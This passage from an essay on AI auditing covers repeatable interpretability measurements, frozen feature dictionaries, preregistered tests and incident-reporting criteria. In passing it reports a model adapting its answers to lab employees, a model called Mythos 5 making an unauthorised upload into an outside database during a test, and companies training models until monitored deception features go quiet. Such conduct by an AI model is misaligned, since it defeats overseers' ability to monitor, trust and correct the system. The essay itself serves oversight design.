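A result is *repeatable* if the same person, using the same method and equipment on the same object, gets nearly the same value again. It is *reproducible* if other people using other equipment also get nearly the same value. Two results are *comparable* if they refer to the same standard, as two lengths do when both trace back to the metre. For a feature, that standard is the exact dictionary, layer, threshold and kind of text. Ana and Ben used different dictionaries for one activation, so they couldn't compare their numbers with each other's even if each got the same numbers every time.

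Laboratories express the first two as the largest difference one should expect between two results. If single results have a standard deviation *s*, two of them will differ by less than the following limit about 95 percent of the time:

limit = 1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s

Suppose a "deception" feature exceeds its threshold in 1 percent of a model's transcripts, and an auditor measures this on random samples of 1,000. The standard deviation of a share *p* in a sample of size *n* is:

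s = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) = 0.31 percentage points

Two samples from an unchanged model should therefore differ by less than about 0.9 points. If other auditors retrain the dictionary first, and their results have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, their limit is about 3.4 points. If the share then rises from 1 to 3 percent in the next version, an auditor who kept her dictionary has found a change, but one who retrained hers can't distinguish the rise from the effect of retraining.

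A frozen dictionary thus makes much smaller changes detectable, but the measurement can still be wrong, because a mislabeled feature will produce the same error every year.

Comparability matters less for explanations of single cases. The investigator needs a repeatable result, and a harder test is whether a colleague who independently chooses a reasonable method reaches the same conclusion.

### What a shared vocabulary would need

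The dictionary should have a version number that covers everything affecting a result, including the encoder and decoder, the layer, the labels, the thresholds and any reference models. The report should give each feature's probability of reappearing when the dictionary is retrained. It should also state how much of the model the dictionary covers, both as a loss in prediction quality and as a share of variance. For every concept in the criterion, the auditor also needs a set of test texts and the share of those texts that the feature detects, because an average can hide a missing concept.

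Somebody has to own the vocabulary. The owner decides when to replace it and publishes a bridge between the old version and the new one. Suppose the old dictionary flags 4 percent of transcripts from this year's model and the new dictionary flags 6 percent of the same transcripts. Next year's model scores 7.5 percent with the new dictionary. A reader of the two annual reports would see a rise from 4 to 7.5 percent, but 2 of the 3.5 points come from the dictionary and 1.5 from the model. (This assumes that the new dictionary would have added the same 2 points for next year's model.)

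The company under audit is a poor choice to own the dictionary, since it could release a new one whenever the old one began to reveal something unfavorable. An audit firm isn't ideal either. Desai questions the objectivity of an evaluator that helped design the controls it reviews, and the same doubt applies to one that built the dictionary. A standards body or a public institute would be safer, but it would need the computing power to keep the dictionary and its reference models running.

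### What an account of one case would need

The investigator should choose her methods before she sees the results. Mahale proposes a protocol for circuits that could be adapted to other explanations. The company first lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each. It also sets the rule for turning results into statements, and publishes this rule as code instead of relying on a language model's judgement. It then runs all the settings and reports how many support the statement it wants to file. Mahale regards a filing without this number as an unaudited assertion.

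The report must also count the settings that led to no result. In Mahale's experiment, the most common statement had 41 percent support among the analyses that found a circuit, but 20 percent among all that ran. With one evaluation metric, 13 of 3,960 analyses found no circuit, while with another, 3,083 found none. More than half of the successful analyses therefore used the first metric. A company that reported only successful analyses could raise the apparent support for a statement by adding settings that rarely fail.

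The range of results across methods shows how much an explanation depends on the analyst's choices, but every method could share the same mistake. The explanation therefore also needs to be tested with an intervention whose outcome the investigator predicted in writing.

### A sample criterion for comparison

No standard contains a criterion of this kind yet. One might read:

Before each release, the provider runs the previous and new versions on the auditor's reference texts in every language the system is offered in. Using the registered dictionary, it reports the share of texts above the threshold for each registered feature and the loss in prediction quality for each version. If either changes by more than the registered limit, the provider examines the texts responsible and tests the feature by intervening on it in the new version.

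The easiest way to cheat would be to train the model until the registered features stop activating. Anthropic avoided using its monitoring features as a training signal for this reason, but an auditor can't easily tell whether another company has done the same. She could keep a second dictionary, trained from a different seed, that the company has never seen. If the published dictionary shows a fall in deception and the private one doesn't, something is wrong. Because a private dictionary makes the audit less open, she should use it only to prompt further questions and base the formal finding on the published one.

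A company could also lobby for a short list of features or generous limits. The criterion can't prevent that, which is another reason for someone other than the company to own the list. If a behaviour moves outside the dictionary, the loss in prediction quality may reveal it, but not if the behaviour is rare. The criterion should therefore be used alongside behavioural tests.

Those tests also have a weakness. In August, the AI lab Transluce reported that models adapt to the person they appear to be talking to (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't. Fixed reference texts reduce the problem because both versions read the same words. The auditor should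 still include texts in which the user is an ordinary customer.

This criterion requires only modest access. The company can run the auditor's program on its own computers and return the results, so it never has to share the weights. The auditor has to be able to confirm that the program ran on the model the company is releasing, and the company has to keep the previous version. An outsider with only the public interface couldn't run the test.

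### A sample criterion for an incident

The second criterion might read:

The provider files an account that separates events recorded in logs from claims about causes. Before testing each causal claim, the provider states which change to the input or the model should alter the outcome, how many replays it will run and how it will count them. It reports all results, including failures, with margins of error. The auditor chooses at least one further change for each claim. Claims without a successful test are labelled as hypotheses.

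Anthropic's July explanation is a good test of this wording. The claim that Mythos 5 uploaded the package because it believed the internet was simulated would have failed the obvious test, since technical evidence that the network was real made no difference in the later replays. Under the criterion, the company could have filed the narrower claim that a plain statement stops the original upload route, but the claim about belief would have remained a hypothesis.

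The number of replays is an opening for gaming. Suppose a company wants to show that an edit has no effect on an action that occurs 45 percent of the time. The margin of error for the difference between two sets of *n* replays is:

margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / n)

With 20 replays in each set, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points, so the test could miss even a large effect. With 400, it is about 7 points. A claim of "no effect" should therefore state the smallest effect the test could have detected. Results also depend on the starting point and the counting rule, as Anthropic's differing rates for the same action in the Mythos 5 transcript showed. For these reasons, the auditor needs to choose some of the tests herself.

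She also needs more access for replays than for the comparison. She needs the exact version of the model, the full transcript with the model's reasoning, and working copies of its tools. She usually can't edit the reasoning through the public interface. She needs activations only if the company makes claims about the model's internals, so the company can avoid having to share them by not making such claims.

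Documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies, says a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. In an incident, an engineer can explain in minutes why the test network had an internet connection. But Chiodo warns that auditors who work alongside the staff may become too friendly to criticise them. The criterion's written predictions and counting rules would help, because they limit how much an auditor's goodwill can affect the findings.

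### Common categories with a free account

Authorities also have to compare incidents with one another. They can start with the harm, without needing a shared vocabulary of internal features. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a common reporting framework for AI incidents with set fields, such as the type and severity of harm. These fields apply even to models that nobody outside the company can inspect, and they stay the same when a developer retrains its model.

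The EU is moving in this direction. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73. According to A&O Shearman, the guidance is meant to align with the OECD's framework and incident monitor. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* says the template has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system. The final guidance was due in August 2025 but was still unpublished in mid-2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

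Counting harms doesn't explain them, so each report should include both the categories and a free-form account of what happened. Regulation B's checklist similarly has a line for other reasons. For the package upload, the categories might record that a model with unintended internet access entered an outside company's database without authorisation during a test. The free-form account would describe the false instruction about the internet and the results of the replays.

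Categories for causes, such as "recklessness" or "deception", should be optional, and "unknown" should be an acceptable answer. A company should use one of these categories only if an intervention supports it. Otherwise the database would fill up with first guesses that people would later count as findings.

Companies may also pick the mildest category that fits, especially when a more serious one brings a two-day deadline. The authority could have someone assign the categories again from the free-form account, without seeing the company's choices. Frequent disagreement in both directions would suggest that the categories are vague, while consistently milder choices by the companies would suggest understatement.
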